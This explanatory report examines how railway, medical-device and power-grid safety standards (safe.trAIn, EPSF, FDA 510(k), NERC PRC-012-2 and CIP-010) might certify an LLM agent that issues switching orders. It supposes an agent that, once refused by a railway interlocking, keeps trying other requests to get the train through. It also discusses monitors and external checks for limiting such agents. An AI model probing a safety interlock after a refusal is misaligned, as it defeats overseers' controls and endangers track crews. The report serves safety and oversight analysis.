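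A company could test this by running the system for about 3,000 hours, or four months. If the system made no unsafe requests, and the test conditions resembled later service, the company could be 95 percent confident that it makes at most one unsafe request per 1,000 hours on average. If the interlocking wrongly granted one in a million of those requests, the rate of granted unsafe requests would be at most 10⁻⁹ an hour.

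That multiplication assumes the interlocking is equally likely to fail on any unsafe request. Repeating a request gives a random hardware fault another chance to cause harm, but rarely exposes a new design fault. If an LLM agent's request is refused, it may try other ways to get the train through, each presenting the interlocking with slightly different conditions. One of these attempts could expose a rare design fault that years of timetable-driven requests had not.

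Acmena describes a monitor that would limit such attempts by disabling the program after more than one refusal in 24 hours. The signaller would then have to take back the work, perhaps at a busy moment, and Acmena warns that this may not be safer.

### Obstacle detection for driverless trains

The best-developed attempts to qualify machine learning for railways concern a narrower task, detecting obstacles in front of a driverless train. Driverless metros largely avoid the need for this by running on protected track, but regional and freight trains cross open country.

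safe.trAIn, a publicly funded German research project, produced an example safety case for a driverless regional train. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), two Siemens engineers, explain its argument in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*. The project listed 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels in the training data. It broke each relevant concern into goals specific to the train, then attached requirements that the evidence could meet or fail, where possible with a numerical threshold. The argument is that the obstacle detector is safe enough if the evidence shows that its developers have sufficiently mitigated every concern. Experts have to set some of the thresholds by judgement, because the effect of a given concern on the safety of the whole train may be unclear.

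Zeller and Schnitzer name methods for 17 of the 22 concerns. They set aside concept drift, a change in what the model is supposed to recognise, because people and other obstacles will look much the same throughout the train's life. The project could not demonstrate mitigation for the other four: the gap between synthetic and real images, unreliability in rare cases, uncertainty in the model's outputs, and data drift, a change in the model's inputs after release.

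These gaps are serious. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which applies the same method to this train, treats synthetic data as one of three especially critical concerns, and rare cases are where an unseen failure mode is most likely to appear. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that such lists may be incomplete, so even success on all 22 concerns would cover only those someone had thought of.

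Thomas and Conrad report that the project considers a 1 percent probability of failure on demand an appropriate objective. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) aim for an hourly rate instead in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. In their example, a driverless freight train travels at up to 120 km/h, and they adopt a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour for reporting clear track when an obstacle is present.

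In their design, a neural network and a conventional image-processing program examine the track separately. A voter, a simple device that compares their results, reports an obstacle if either of them finds one. Three of these two-channel modules, each trained differently, feed a second voter that brakes the train as soon as they disagree. The calculation is short:

- Each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both channels in a module miss the same obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016.
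- All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³, or about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
- An obstacle or a degraded image appears twice a day, or 0.083 times an hour, so the hazard rate is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour.

This is almost 300 times better than the target. With the same inputs, a single module would have a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ an hour (the paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵), so the result depends almost entirely on redundancy.

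Redundancy helps only if the channels fail independently. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for the two channels in each module. For every test image, they would identify the pixels that determined each channel's answer, then check statistically whether the two sets of pixels are related. The test is useful but indirect, because two channels could rely on different pixels and still both miss a grey object at dusk. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the three modules are independent of each other because they have different training and software.

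A small dependence between the channels' failures would invalidate the result. If the system encounters two obstacles a day, it can miss about one in 830,000 and still meet the target. If one obstacle in 830,000 were of a kind that all six channels miss, those misses alone would reach that limit. This would be a common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once.

The calculation also assumes that the ordinary hardware and software, built to SIL 4, contain no remaining design faults, and that at least one channel detects when fog or snow has spoiled its images. Gleirscher and colleagues would look for kinds of obstacle that the network does not recognise at all by drawing random images from a large database until an unrecognised kind of a given frequency would very probably have appeared. This works only if the database contains obstacles in roughly the proportions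 that trains meet.

Under EN 50129, redundancy counts as an argument only against random hardware faults, but a neural network's errors are systematic. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore conclude that the current European railway standards alone cannot support certification, and propose using UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

A railway could copy the voting scheme for the signaller's agent, so that a request goes ahead only if several agents agree. But it would be harder to show that the agents' errors are independent, because language models from different suppliers learn from much of the same text, and a message that is ambiguous to one will often be ambiguous to the others.

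### The French conditions, and what a fixed task makes possible

EPSF's note describes itself as an initial collection of thoughts from an organisation without expertise in machine learning. It is still one of the clearest statements of what a railway authority would want to see. EPSF sets four conditions:

1. The company can demonstrate an accuracy level for each output within a stated scope of use.
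2. It monitors the system so that this accuracy lasts.
3. After an incident, investigators can reproduce what the model did.
4. Operators and investigators have the skills and tools to judge its outputs critically.

EPSF illustrates the accuracy condition with a simplified obstacle detector that has six possible outputs: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock and smoke. The train brakes for a human, animal, tree or rock. It speeds up for smoke, because a fire beside the track could spread to a stopped train. Only the accuracy figures for "no obstacle" and "smoke" therefore matter to the safety demonstration. It can be limited to these two because the designers know every possible output and how the train will respond to each.

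The signaller's agent has no comparable list. Even with only 100 routes to choose from, a sequence of ten requests could take 10²⁰ forms, and whether a request is dangerous depends on the earlier ones and on what the messages contained. Its scope of use is also harder to state. For a camera, EPSF would specify limits on speed, daylight and weather, which instruments can check, but no instrument can check whether a track worker's message is within the range of messages on which the company tested the agent.

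Monitoring would also have to cover concept drift. safe.trAIn could set this aside because a person on the track will look the same in twenty years. But operating rules, timetables and staff abbreviations change, so a phrase that once meant a line was open might later mean something else.

The condition on reproducing incidents is easier to meet. EPSF currently interprets it to mean that learning stops before the system enters service and that a robust recorder stores the inputs. A company could freeze its own copy of a language model, but it would also have to store everything the agent had read, every reply from its tools and the random choices made in generating its text. If it rented the model, it would need the supplier to guarantee that the same version would remain available.

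EPSF also discusses in detail only models that supply information to a conventional decision program and models that assist a person. It leaves aside models that make a safety decision themselves, such as an agent that lifts a block on its own. An agent that only advises the signaller would be covered, provided the signaller had other means of checking its advice. But EPSF assumes that a person cannot detect an omission this way. If the agent overlooked the message about the fallen tree, the signaller would have no advice to check.

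## Medical devices: comparison with an existing device, and benefit weighed against risk

Comparison with an existing system, one of three options on European railways, is the usual way onto the market for medical devices in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears roughly 3,000 devices a year because their makers have shown that they are comparable to devices already on sale, and approves only a few dozen entirely on their own evidence. No general rule sets a maximum failure rate, and the FDA may accept a device that will injure some patients if it helps enough others.

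### Three routes to the American market

US law sorts devices by risk into class I (such as tongue depressors), class II (such as infusion pumps) and class III (such as artificial heart valves). Makers can sell most class I devices without prior review.

Most class II devices need 510(k) clearance. The maker picks a predicate device, one already legally on the US market, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the maker must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Most submissions contain no clinical trial. The maker of an infusion pump, for example, might compare the pump's flow rates and alarms with those of the predicate in bench tests.

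A novel device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask for De Novo classification, which requires evidence about the device itself. The FDA grants the request if general rules, alone or with "special controls" written for that type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Special controls might require a particular test or warning label. After the FDA grants the request, makers of later devices can use this one as a predicate.

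Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The maker must provide valid scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

If the control-room agent were a medical device, its maker might propose a conventional program that fills in switching orders as the predicate. The two would have the same intended use, but only the agent could mistake one crew's report for two. That possible error raises a different question of safety, so the comparison should fail. Because the error could kill someone, the agent would probably need premarket approval.

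### The criticism of predicates

A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so a device may be many steps removed from any device tested in patients. Suppose each of ten successive devices fails 5 percent more often than its predicate, a difference too small for most bench tests to detect. The tenth then fails 63 percent more often than the original, although every comparison looked acceptable.

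The best-known case is DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip, which the FDA cleared without a clinical trial. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the hip's chain of predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after British registry data showed that surgeons had to replace about one in eight within five years.

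*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered to involve a risk of grave harm or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 had come through 510(k) and 21 through premarket approval. Also in 2011, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* that 510(k) generally does not evaluate safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it.

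Defenders of 510(k) reply that it accounts for most serious recalls because most devices go through it. At about 3,000 clearances a year, 80 recalls in five years is roughly one for every 190 clearances. Ralph Hall, a law professor who studied the same period, told Congress in 2011 that more than 99.5 percent of 510(k) submissions had not led to the most serious kind of recall. Many recalls result from manufacturing faults, which a clinical trial before release would not have revealed. If every modified pump needed its own trial, hospitals would wait longer for improvements, including safer alarms.

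These are good replies to the raw count, but they do not settle whether weaknesses pass from predicates to later devices. Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* and found that devices whose predicates had been subject to the most serious kind of recall were about 6.4 times as likely to face such a recall. Part of the excess may come from types of device that are hard to make safe whatever their predicates. Still, a predicate's recall history is easy to check, and the result suggests that reviewers should give it weight.

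AI devices have a shorter record. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 authorised devices to 182 recalls, about 43 percent of which came within a year of authorisation. More testing before release might have caught the problems that surfaced this early. Nearly all of these devices do narrow tasks such as marking suspicious areas on a scan, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an LLM agent would fail.

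### Accepting a known risk for a benefit

A safety integrity level limits dangerous failures regardless of how useful the equipment is. The FDA instead asks whether a device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. In 2011, for example, it approved a heart valve that doctors insert through an artery. *Transcatheter Aortic-Valve Implantation for Aortic Stenosis in Patients Who Cannot Undergo Surgery* (Leon, Smith and colleagues, 2010) compared the valve with standard care in 358 patients. Within 30 days, 5.0 percent of patients who got the valve had a major stroke, against 1.1 percent of those who got standard care. After a year, 30.7 percent of the valve group had died, against 50.7 percent of the standard-care group. Per 1,000 patients, that is about 39 more major strokes and 200 fewer deaths.

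Manufacturers apply similar reasoning to individual hazards under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. They estimate how probable and how severe each harm is, then compare the result with their own limits, since the standard sets none. If a risk is too high, they first try to remove or reduce it by changing the design, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings last. If the remaining risk, called the residual risk, still exceeds the limit and they cannot practicably reduce it further, they may accept it only if evidence shows that the benefits of the intended use outweigh it. Otherwise they must change the device or narrow its use. They must also judge all the residual risks together, tell users about the significant ones, and keep collecting information once the device is on sale.

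This approach could allow a control-room agent that the SIL approach would reject. If the human staff issue three dangerous orders a year and the agent would issue one, the agent would exceed the SIL 1 ceiling, but the crews would be safer with it.

The company would first have to know how often people make this particular error, and the switching survey does not report that rate separately. Fairness is also a problem. The patient who risks a stroke from the valve is the one who may live longer, whereas if the agent were only as safe as the staff but cheaper, the company would benefit while the crews carried the risk, including any new kinds of error. A benefit-risk argument for the agent is therefore much stronger if the benefit is fewer dangerous orders rather than lower costs.

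### Software graded by the harm it could do

IEC 62304, the main international standard for developing medical software, avoids failure rates altogether. Under the 2015 amendment, developers sort software by the worst harm it could contribute to, after allowing for safeguards outside the software:

- Class A software cannot lead to an unacceptable risk.
- Class B software could lead to an unacceptable risk of injury, but not of serious injury.
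- Class C software could lead to an unacceptable risk of serious injury or death.

When choosing the class, developers must assume that the probability of software failure is 1. The class determines how much work they must do and record. For example, only class C requires a detailed design for every software unit. Like a software SIL, the class certifies the development process, but it has no associated failure rate.

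Assuming failure suits an LLM well, because no one has to defend an estimate of how likely failure is. The company would assume that the control-room agent will someday order a line back into service while a crew is working on it, and ask what else would prevent harm. If the only safeguard is that a colleague might notice, the agent belongs in class C. A separate system that reliably blocks such orders could justify a lower class.

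The standard also has a category called "software of unknown provenance" for software that a device maker did not develop under the standard's rules. It covers generally available software that was not written for medical devices, such as an operating system, and older software without adequate development records. A general-purpose LLM fits the first description almost exactly.

The obligations that come with the category fit an LLM less well. For class B and C software, the device maker must specify what the outside component needs to do and how well, identify its exact version, check the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could cause a hazard, and evaluate updates. A database supplier can publish a fault such as "dates after 2038 sort incorrectly", which engineers can reproduce and avoid. An LLM's tendency to misread ambiguous messages has no such clearly defined conditions,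 and the supplier can rarely remove it with a patch that leaves everything else unchanged. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the device maker may not know which version answered a given request.

The category can include an LLM, but its controls depend on the product being stable and having faults that someone can list. They would help most where the rest of the device limits what the model can affect.

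### UpDoc: a language model around a fixed dose calculator

One cleared device, the diabetes app UpDoc, appears to be built this way. It helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin according to a plan set by their doctor. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or chat. The language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, as Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains. FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc on December 23, 85 days after receiving the submission. The following June, the company announced it as the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing LLMs, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

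The predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin-dose calculator in which patients type their readings. Both devices fall under a regulation for calculators of lung function, which shows how broadly such categories can be applied. The company ran no clinical trial. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks clinical studies "Not applicable" and relies on software documentation and usability studies with patients and clinicians. It mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model, and it gives no figure for how often that service records a patient's words incorrectly.

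That figure matters because a correct algorithm can still calculate a harmful dose from a wrong number. If a patient says "sixty-two", which is dangerously low, and the app records 162, the algorithm may raise the dose. To limit the damage, the system by default allows each adjustment to change the dose by at most 20 percent. It also locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if they report a new symptom that the doctor's plan does not cover. The lock works only if the model recognises the symptom in what the patient says.

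The control-room agent could copy this design. An LLM would talk to the crews and fill in a form, and a fixed program would release a line only when the form showed that every crew had finished. This would prevent the agent from inventing its own switching plan. But if the LLM took one crew's report to cover both crews, as in the original example, it would enter "finished" twice and the program would release the line. To prevent this error, each crew's confirmation would have to reach the program without passing through the LLM.

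It is unclear whether UpDoc counts as the first authorised generative AI device. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, which produces text or images. The FDA may regard UpDoc as a dose calculator with a new way to enter data. That month, the FDA also cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray tool, which Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes as built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The tool marks suspected abnormalities on an image but does not converse or act.

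### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer must normally obtain a new 510(k) clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness. AI developers revise their models often, so Congress created an exception in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without further review.

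FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts: the specific changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop and test each one and what results it must achieve, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. A person may apply the changes, or the software may apply them automatically as it learns. The current version (2025) keeps these parts and covers all three routes to market. To guard against drift along the chain of predicates, a later maker that uses the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

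UpDoc's plan covers changes such as adding new insulin products, adjusting default blood-sugar targets and connecting new glucose monitors. Each revision must pass every automated test and keep the dose calculation deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. The plan also classes Spanish or Mandarin support as a user-interface improvement. If that support went beyond translating menus and let patients converse in those languages, the model would have to interpret different ways of reporting symptoms, and its error rate could change.

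None of the plan's categories mentions replacing the language model. An unannounced update by an LLM vendor would fall outside almost any such plan, because the device maker could not describe the change beforehand or test it before it reached patients. If the update could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker would need a new 510(k), and the FDA warns that selling the device without one breaks the law. A maker can avoid this by contracting for a fixed version of the model, but only until the vendor retires that version.

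Some makers would rather detect changes than forbid them. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the consultancy asking the FDA in 2024 whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch a vendor's unannounced change. The answer depends on how common the errors are. If the test uses 200 new cases a night and an update doubles the error rate from 1 to 2 percent, the expected number of errors rises from two to four. An alarm set to sound at six or more errors would sound falsely about once in 60 nights and catch the change on about one night in five, so the maker would probably know within a week or two.

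The same test would be useless for detecting the control-room agent's dangerous failure. At the SIL 1 ceiling of one such failure in 208,000 requests, running 200 cases a night would produce one on average every three years or so, and an update could double the rate without anyone noticing.

### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

The FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed generative AI in November 2024 and again in November 2025, focusing the second time on mental health devices. Many companies then expected draft guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Instead, on August 18, 2026, the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which states that it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.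 By November it had received more than 500 comments with competing advice (RAPS's *GenAI*), so formal rules may not come soon.

The paper grades each function by what it does and by the consequences of a wrong output. The first scale has four levels, which are giving general information, directing someone to act, acting under supervision, and acting alone. In examples from the paper reported by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, but telling a patient how to adjust insulin ranks high, even though the patient makes the change. A reminder to "talk to your doctor" does not lower the grade. A control-room agent that issues its own orders would rank highest on both scales.

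For evidence before release, the FDA borrows from how medicine qualifies doctors, since no one can test a chatbot on every possible conversation, just as no one tests a doctor on every possible patient. The maker would first run benchmarks on the complete device, not just the underlying model. These would test, for example, whether it recognises emergencies, admits uncertainty, answers reworded questions consistently and, if it is an agent, notices tool errors and stops for human approval before an irreversible step. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Possible methods include testing on past cases, running the device on live cases while hiding its outputs from those giving care ("shadow deployment"), and a prospective trial.

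The comparison with doctors has limits. A medical exam works partly because examiners know a good deal about what else someone who passes can do. The agent in PhysicianBench found the right records but still chose the wrong adrenal disease, a failure that an exam on medical knowledge might not reveal. A model may also have seen a public benchmark during training. Finally, a model's blind spot affects patients everywhere the model is used, not just the patients of one doctor.

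Covington notes that the paper also does not say how much testing each part of the grid would require. Even if the control-room agent handled 1,000 test requests without a dangerous order, the company could be 95 percent confident only that the true rate was below about 0.3 percent. At 18,250 requests a year, that rate would still allow about 55 dangerous orders. Before testing, makers are supposed to derive their pass marks from a device's design requirements, but Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper does not discuss how to write such requirements for software with varied outputs.

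Device makers often build on another company's model, whose training and known weaknesses they cannot inspect. The FDA suggests that model developers could file this information confidentially with the agency and let device makers cite it. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, argues that the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, because a study before release tests one version of a model in one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz points out that the FDA has offered a similar arrangement for other devices but has been reluctant to follow through.

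The FDA goes further in a pilot programme called TEMPO. It does not enforce the requirement for authorisation before release for selected devices that help treat chronic conditions, but the makers must collect and report data on real use. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not evaluated how effective the devices are for these uses. *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that two of the first four participants use generative AI. One of them, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

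Monitoring after release can replace evidence gathered before it only if failures are frequent enough to measure and mild enough to tolerate in the meantime. An app that often gives poor dietary advice might meet both conditions. The control-room agent meets neither, because its dangerous orders would be rare and the first one the company recorded might kill a crew member.

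## Grid control: limiting the worst a malfunction can do

Engineers assess North America's bulk power grid, meaning its larger power plants and the high-voltage network that connects them, by assuming that a component will fail and calculating whether the grid would survive. The grid's rules mostly don't set a failure rate for control software. Assuming a failure makes its cause matter much less, so the approach is attractive for an AI system whose failure modes are only partly known.

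The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory standards. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and can enforce them.

### Surviving the loss of any one element

Under the single-contingency principle, a grid must stay within its limits after losing any one major element, such as a line, a transformer or a generating unit. Suppose a power plant has three units of 300 megawatts (MW) each and sends its output to a city over two lines, each able to carry 600 MW. Normally each line carries 450 MW. If lightning disables one, the other has to carry 900 MW, 50% more than its limit. It may overheat, sag into a tree and disconnect. Power then shifts to other lines in the region, which may overload in turn, a chain of failures that engineers call cascading.

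The owner could build a third line or never run the plant above 600 MW. A cheaper solution is a remedial action scheme, automatic logic that monitors both lines and disconnects one generating unit as soon as either is lost. Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, count 552 such schemes in North America as of about 2016, just over half of them in the west. They quote NERC's definition, which says a scheme detects "predetermined system conditions" and automatically takes corrective action.

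After any loss, operators must also readjust the grid so that it can survive the next one. They can do this only if they know what is out of service, which is why the alarm failure in the 2003 blackout mattered so much.

### How a remedial action scheme gets approved

A faulty scheme can itself endanger the grid, so NERC's *PRC-012-2* sets out a procedure for admitting one:

1. Before the scheme enters service, its owner sends a set of documents to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area. They describe the conditions that trigger the scheme, the actions it takes, its logic and settings, and how the owner will test it. They also include studies of what would happen if a component malfunctioned.
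2. The coordinator reviews the documents and replies in writing within four full calendar months, unless the two agree on another schedule.
3. The owner resolves every reliability issue the coordinator has raised. Only then may the scheme enter service.
4. At least every five years, the organisation that plans the area's grid evaluates the scheme again, because new lines or power plants may have changed its effects.
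5. At least every six years, the owner tests how the scheme functions, either from end to end or in segments. A correct operation in service counts as a test of the segments that took part.

Whenever the scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, the owner has 120 days to analyse what happened. If the analysis reveals a deficiency, the owner has six months to submit a plan for correcting it.

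Most of the evidence in this procedure before release consists of grid simulations, and the reviewer is an organisation with a wide view of the region and usually no stake in the scheme. The procedure does not require a set number of trouble-free hours or a probability of failure.

### Acting wrongly and failing to act

The studies have to cover two kinds of failure. In the first, a single component's malfunction makes the scheme act when it should not. Even then, the grid must remain stable, without cascading, and equipment loadings and voltages must stay within their limits.

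At the example plant, a faulty sensor might report that a line is out when both are working, and the scheme would disconnect a 300 MW unit unnecessarily. Most large grids can absorb that loss. But if a fault in the controller could disconnect all three units, the study has to show that the grid can lose 900 MW at once. Otherwise, the owner must change the design so that no single component can send all three disconnect signals.

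In the second kind of failure, a component of the scheme fails when a line really is lost. The grid must meet the same performance requirements as if the scheme had worked. With only one controller, the example scheme would fail this test because the remaining line would carry 900 MW.

A second controller helps if the first fails to act, but if either one can disconnect a unit by itself, it also adds another way to act wrongly. With three controllers that act by majority vote, one faulty controller can neither trigger the scheme nor block it. Henneberg and Erwin also mention "overarming", which means disconnecting more than necessary. If the example scheme ordered two units off instead of one, a single stuck circuit breaker would still leave the line at 600 MW.

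### The limited impact designation

A scheme qualifies as limited impact if it cannot cause or contribute to cascading, instability, voltage collapse or similar wide-area failures, whether it acts wrongly or fails to act. The owner proposes the designation and supplies the supporting studies, and the reliability coordinator decides whether to grant it.

The example scheme might qualify as limited impact. If it failed to act, the second line would exceed its rating and might disconnect, and the owner would have to show that the effects would stay within a known area. NERC accepts some local overloading if they would. A limited impact scheme is exempt from both single-component tests, and its owner has to test how it functions only once every 12 years. The owner's designation must still be confirmed in the evaluation every five years.

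When the standard came in, NERC gave the designation automatically to schemes that two regions had already classed as local. The western definition covered schemes whose failure to operate would cause the loss of less than 300 MW of customer demand and less than 1,000 MW of generation, and would not violate the region's planning criteria. It did not mention acting wrongly, so some schemes may have received the lighter treatment without anyone checking the effects of wrong action, which the designation is also meant to limit. The periodic evaluation covers both failure to operate and wrong action. Texas RE (2025), a regional body that enforces NERC's standards, lists January 1, 2026 as the date for the first round.

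### What the reviewer does not need to know

The reviewer of the example scheme can approve it without knowing why a controller might malfunction, because a worn contact, a programming error and a failure mode nobody has imagined could all lead to the same few results. With three units to disconnect, there are only eight combinations, including disconnecting none, and an engineer can simulate them all. IEC 62304 similarly directs medical software developers to assume that the software will fail, but grid engineers can go further because they have a detailed model of what happens after a failure.

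The weak point in this reasoning is the word "single". A study that tests the failure of one controller at a time would miss a common-cause failure, such as a design fault in a program that three voting controllers share. The reviewer can therefore ignore the cause of a malfunction only if there is good reason to believe it will not affect several components at once.

The tests also do not cover how often a scheme malfunctions. A scheme that needlessly disconnected a 300 MW unit every week would pass the first test, provided the grid survived each time. The owner's analysis after each operation is meant to address this, but it begins only once the scheme is in service.

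### Where an LLM agent breaks the analysis

PRC-012-2 probably would not apply to the control-room agent, because the agent handles requests from crews and does not respond to predetermined grid conditions. The company could still use the standard's reasoning and ask whether the grid would withstand the agent's worst malfunction.

Failure to act is the easier malfunction to limit. If the agent stops working, requests wait until staff take over. The delay is tolerable on most days, as long as the company keeps enough people who can still write switching orders. After a storm, when crews need dozens of orders to restore supply, the delay could prolong a blackout.

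Acting wrongly is much harder to analyse. The reviewer has seen the list of actions a remedial action scheme can take, and each follows from stated conditions. The agent also has a list of permitted actions, but it decides which to combine and in what order.

Suppose four lines supply a city that needs 900 MW, and each can carry 500 MW. With line A out for repair, the other three carry 300 MW each, and if one of them failed, the remaining two would carry 450 MW each. Taking out any one line is therefore acceptable, and an engineer could have approved each of the four outages in advance. On Monday the agent takes out line A. On Tuesday, while line A is still out, another crew asks for line B, and the agent grants the request. The last two lines now carry 450 MW each, which is within their limits, but if a lightning strike disabled either one, the other would have to carry all 900 MW. The agent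 has used only permitted actions, but the grid can no longer lose a line without an overload.

The company cannot solve this by studying every sequence beforehand. If the agent can operate 200 switching devices, there are 200 single operations to study, but about 300 billion ordered sequences of five different devices. Simulating one sequence a second would take more than 9,600 years. Even if only the final state mattered, there would be about 2.5 billion sets of five devices, regardless of order, and simulating them at the same rate would take 80 years.

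A better method is to check each command just before it takes effect. Control rooms already have software that simulates the loss of each important element, starting from the grid's current state. The same software could simulate the agent's command first, then each possible loss after it, and reject the command if any result broke a limit. This check would have stopped the agent from taking line B out of service. It requires one set of studies per command instead of billions in advance, and it works whatever the agent's reason for the command.

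But the check depends on accurate information about the grid. If the agent or a person has wrongly recorded line A as back in service, the software will approve the outage of line B. The company would have to get each switch's position from sensors, not from anything the agent writes.

The check also covers only the lines, loads and generators that the model represents. If the agent re-energises a line while a crew is working on it, power flows may improve, so the check could still approve the order. This failure could kill two people and still count as limited impact, because PRC-012-2 defines the worst outcomes as wide-area grid failures. A company that borrowed the "limited impact" designation for switching would have to add injury to workers to those outcomes. An agent with authority to return lines to service could then qualify only if something outside it reliably blocked orders that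 endangered a crew.

The agent may also repeat a mistake before staff notice it. Staff notice at once when a remedial action scheme wrongly disconnects a generator, but they might take four hours to notice that the agent has misunderstood how one contractor reports finished work. The agent may apply that misunderstanding to every request from the contractor, and at 2.1 requests an hour it would handle about eight in that time. The study would have to cover the combined effect of eight wrong orders.

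The company could instead limit the agent's authority so that even the worst combination of open and closed lines would not harm the wider grid. Suppose the agent may switch only ten lines, each of which supplies one town with at most 25 MW. Those lines have 1,024 combinations, which would take 17 minutes to simulate at one per second. In the worst case all ten towns would lose power, a loss of 250 MW, below the old western limit of 300 MW. Separate equipment would have to enforce the restriction, since the agent might not follow an instruction. But most of the 50 daily requests would go back to human staff, and crews on those ten lines would still need their own protection.

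### When a change needs a new review

An approved scheme needs another review if its owner makes a functional modification. NERC counts five kinds: changes to the conditions the scheme monitors, the actions it takes, its hardware (other than like-for-like replacement), its logic (other than correcting errors), and its redundancy.

The standard gives examples of which changes to a scheme need a new review. An owner may replace an old relay with a modern programmable one without review if the new relay performs only the old functions, but using it to add new logic is a functional modification and needs review. Lowering the power flow at which a scheme arms from 500 MW to 450 MW does not need review if nothing else changes. A scheme does need review if the owner of a plant with two lines connects one of them to a new group of customers, so that the scheme has to monitor three lines.

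The exceptions depend on an engineer being able to tell which part of the logic has changed. When a scheme returns for review, the coordinator needs to examine only the modification and a summary of what the scheme already does. An update to a language model cannot be isolated in this way, even if its vendor describes it as a correction, because retraining rarely changes only one behaviour. By the reasoning of PRC-012-2, a new model would be a functional modification of the whole agent.

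If a threshold moves from 500 MW to 450 MW, an engineer can work out that the scheme will behave differently only when the flow is between those two values. Nobody can derive a similar range for even a small change to the agent's written instructions. If every new model took four months to review and the vendor retired each version after a year, the company would have a review under way a third of the time.

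### Model updates under CIP-010

NERC's cybersecurity rules include a separate standard, *CIP-010-4* (the version now in force), which is meant to prevent and detect unauthorised changes to computers. It applies to systems whose compromise could have a medium or high impact on the bulk grid. We assume that the control-room agent is part of such a system.

The company must keep a baseline record of each computer's operating system, installed software and versions, custom software, open network ports and security patches. Before changing any of these, it must authorise the change and identify the security controls it could affect. Afterwards, it must check that those controls still work and update the record within 30 days. For high-impact systems, it must also test the change beforehand where technically feasible.

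If the company runs the model on its own servers, a new version should go through this process as a software change. But the tests concern controls such as remote access, passwords and protection against malicious code. An update that left all of these intact would pass even if it doubled the chance that the agent treats one crew's report as covering two crews.

If the vendor runs the model, the process may never start. The software on the company's computers sends a request and receives an answer, and it stays the same when the vendor replaces the model. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that such an update can change a tool's behaviour without changing the baseline. The standard's wording supports this, because the baseline items describe what is on the company's own equipment.

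NERC's next version, *CIP-010-5*, is unlikely to close the gap. It drops the fixed baseline and requires authorisation for changes that alter the behaviour of a cybersecurity control. It gives software updates as an example of changes that may do this, so updating a model on the company's own servers could still trigger a review. But the company defines which changes count, and it could reasonably decide that new weights change how the agent reads messages without altering the behaviour of any security control.

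FERC approved this version in March 2026 in its order *Virtualization Reliability Standards*. The version takes effect in 2028, but companies may adopt it earlier. NERC wrote it mainly for virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can move between physical servers, so a record tied to one server makes little sense for them.

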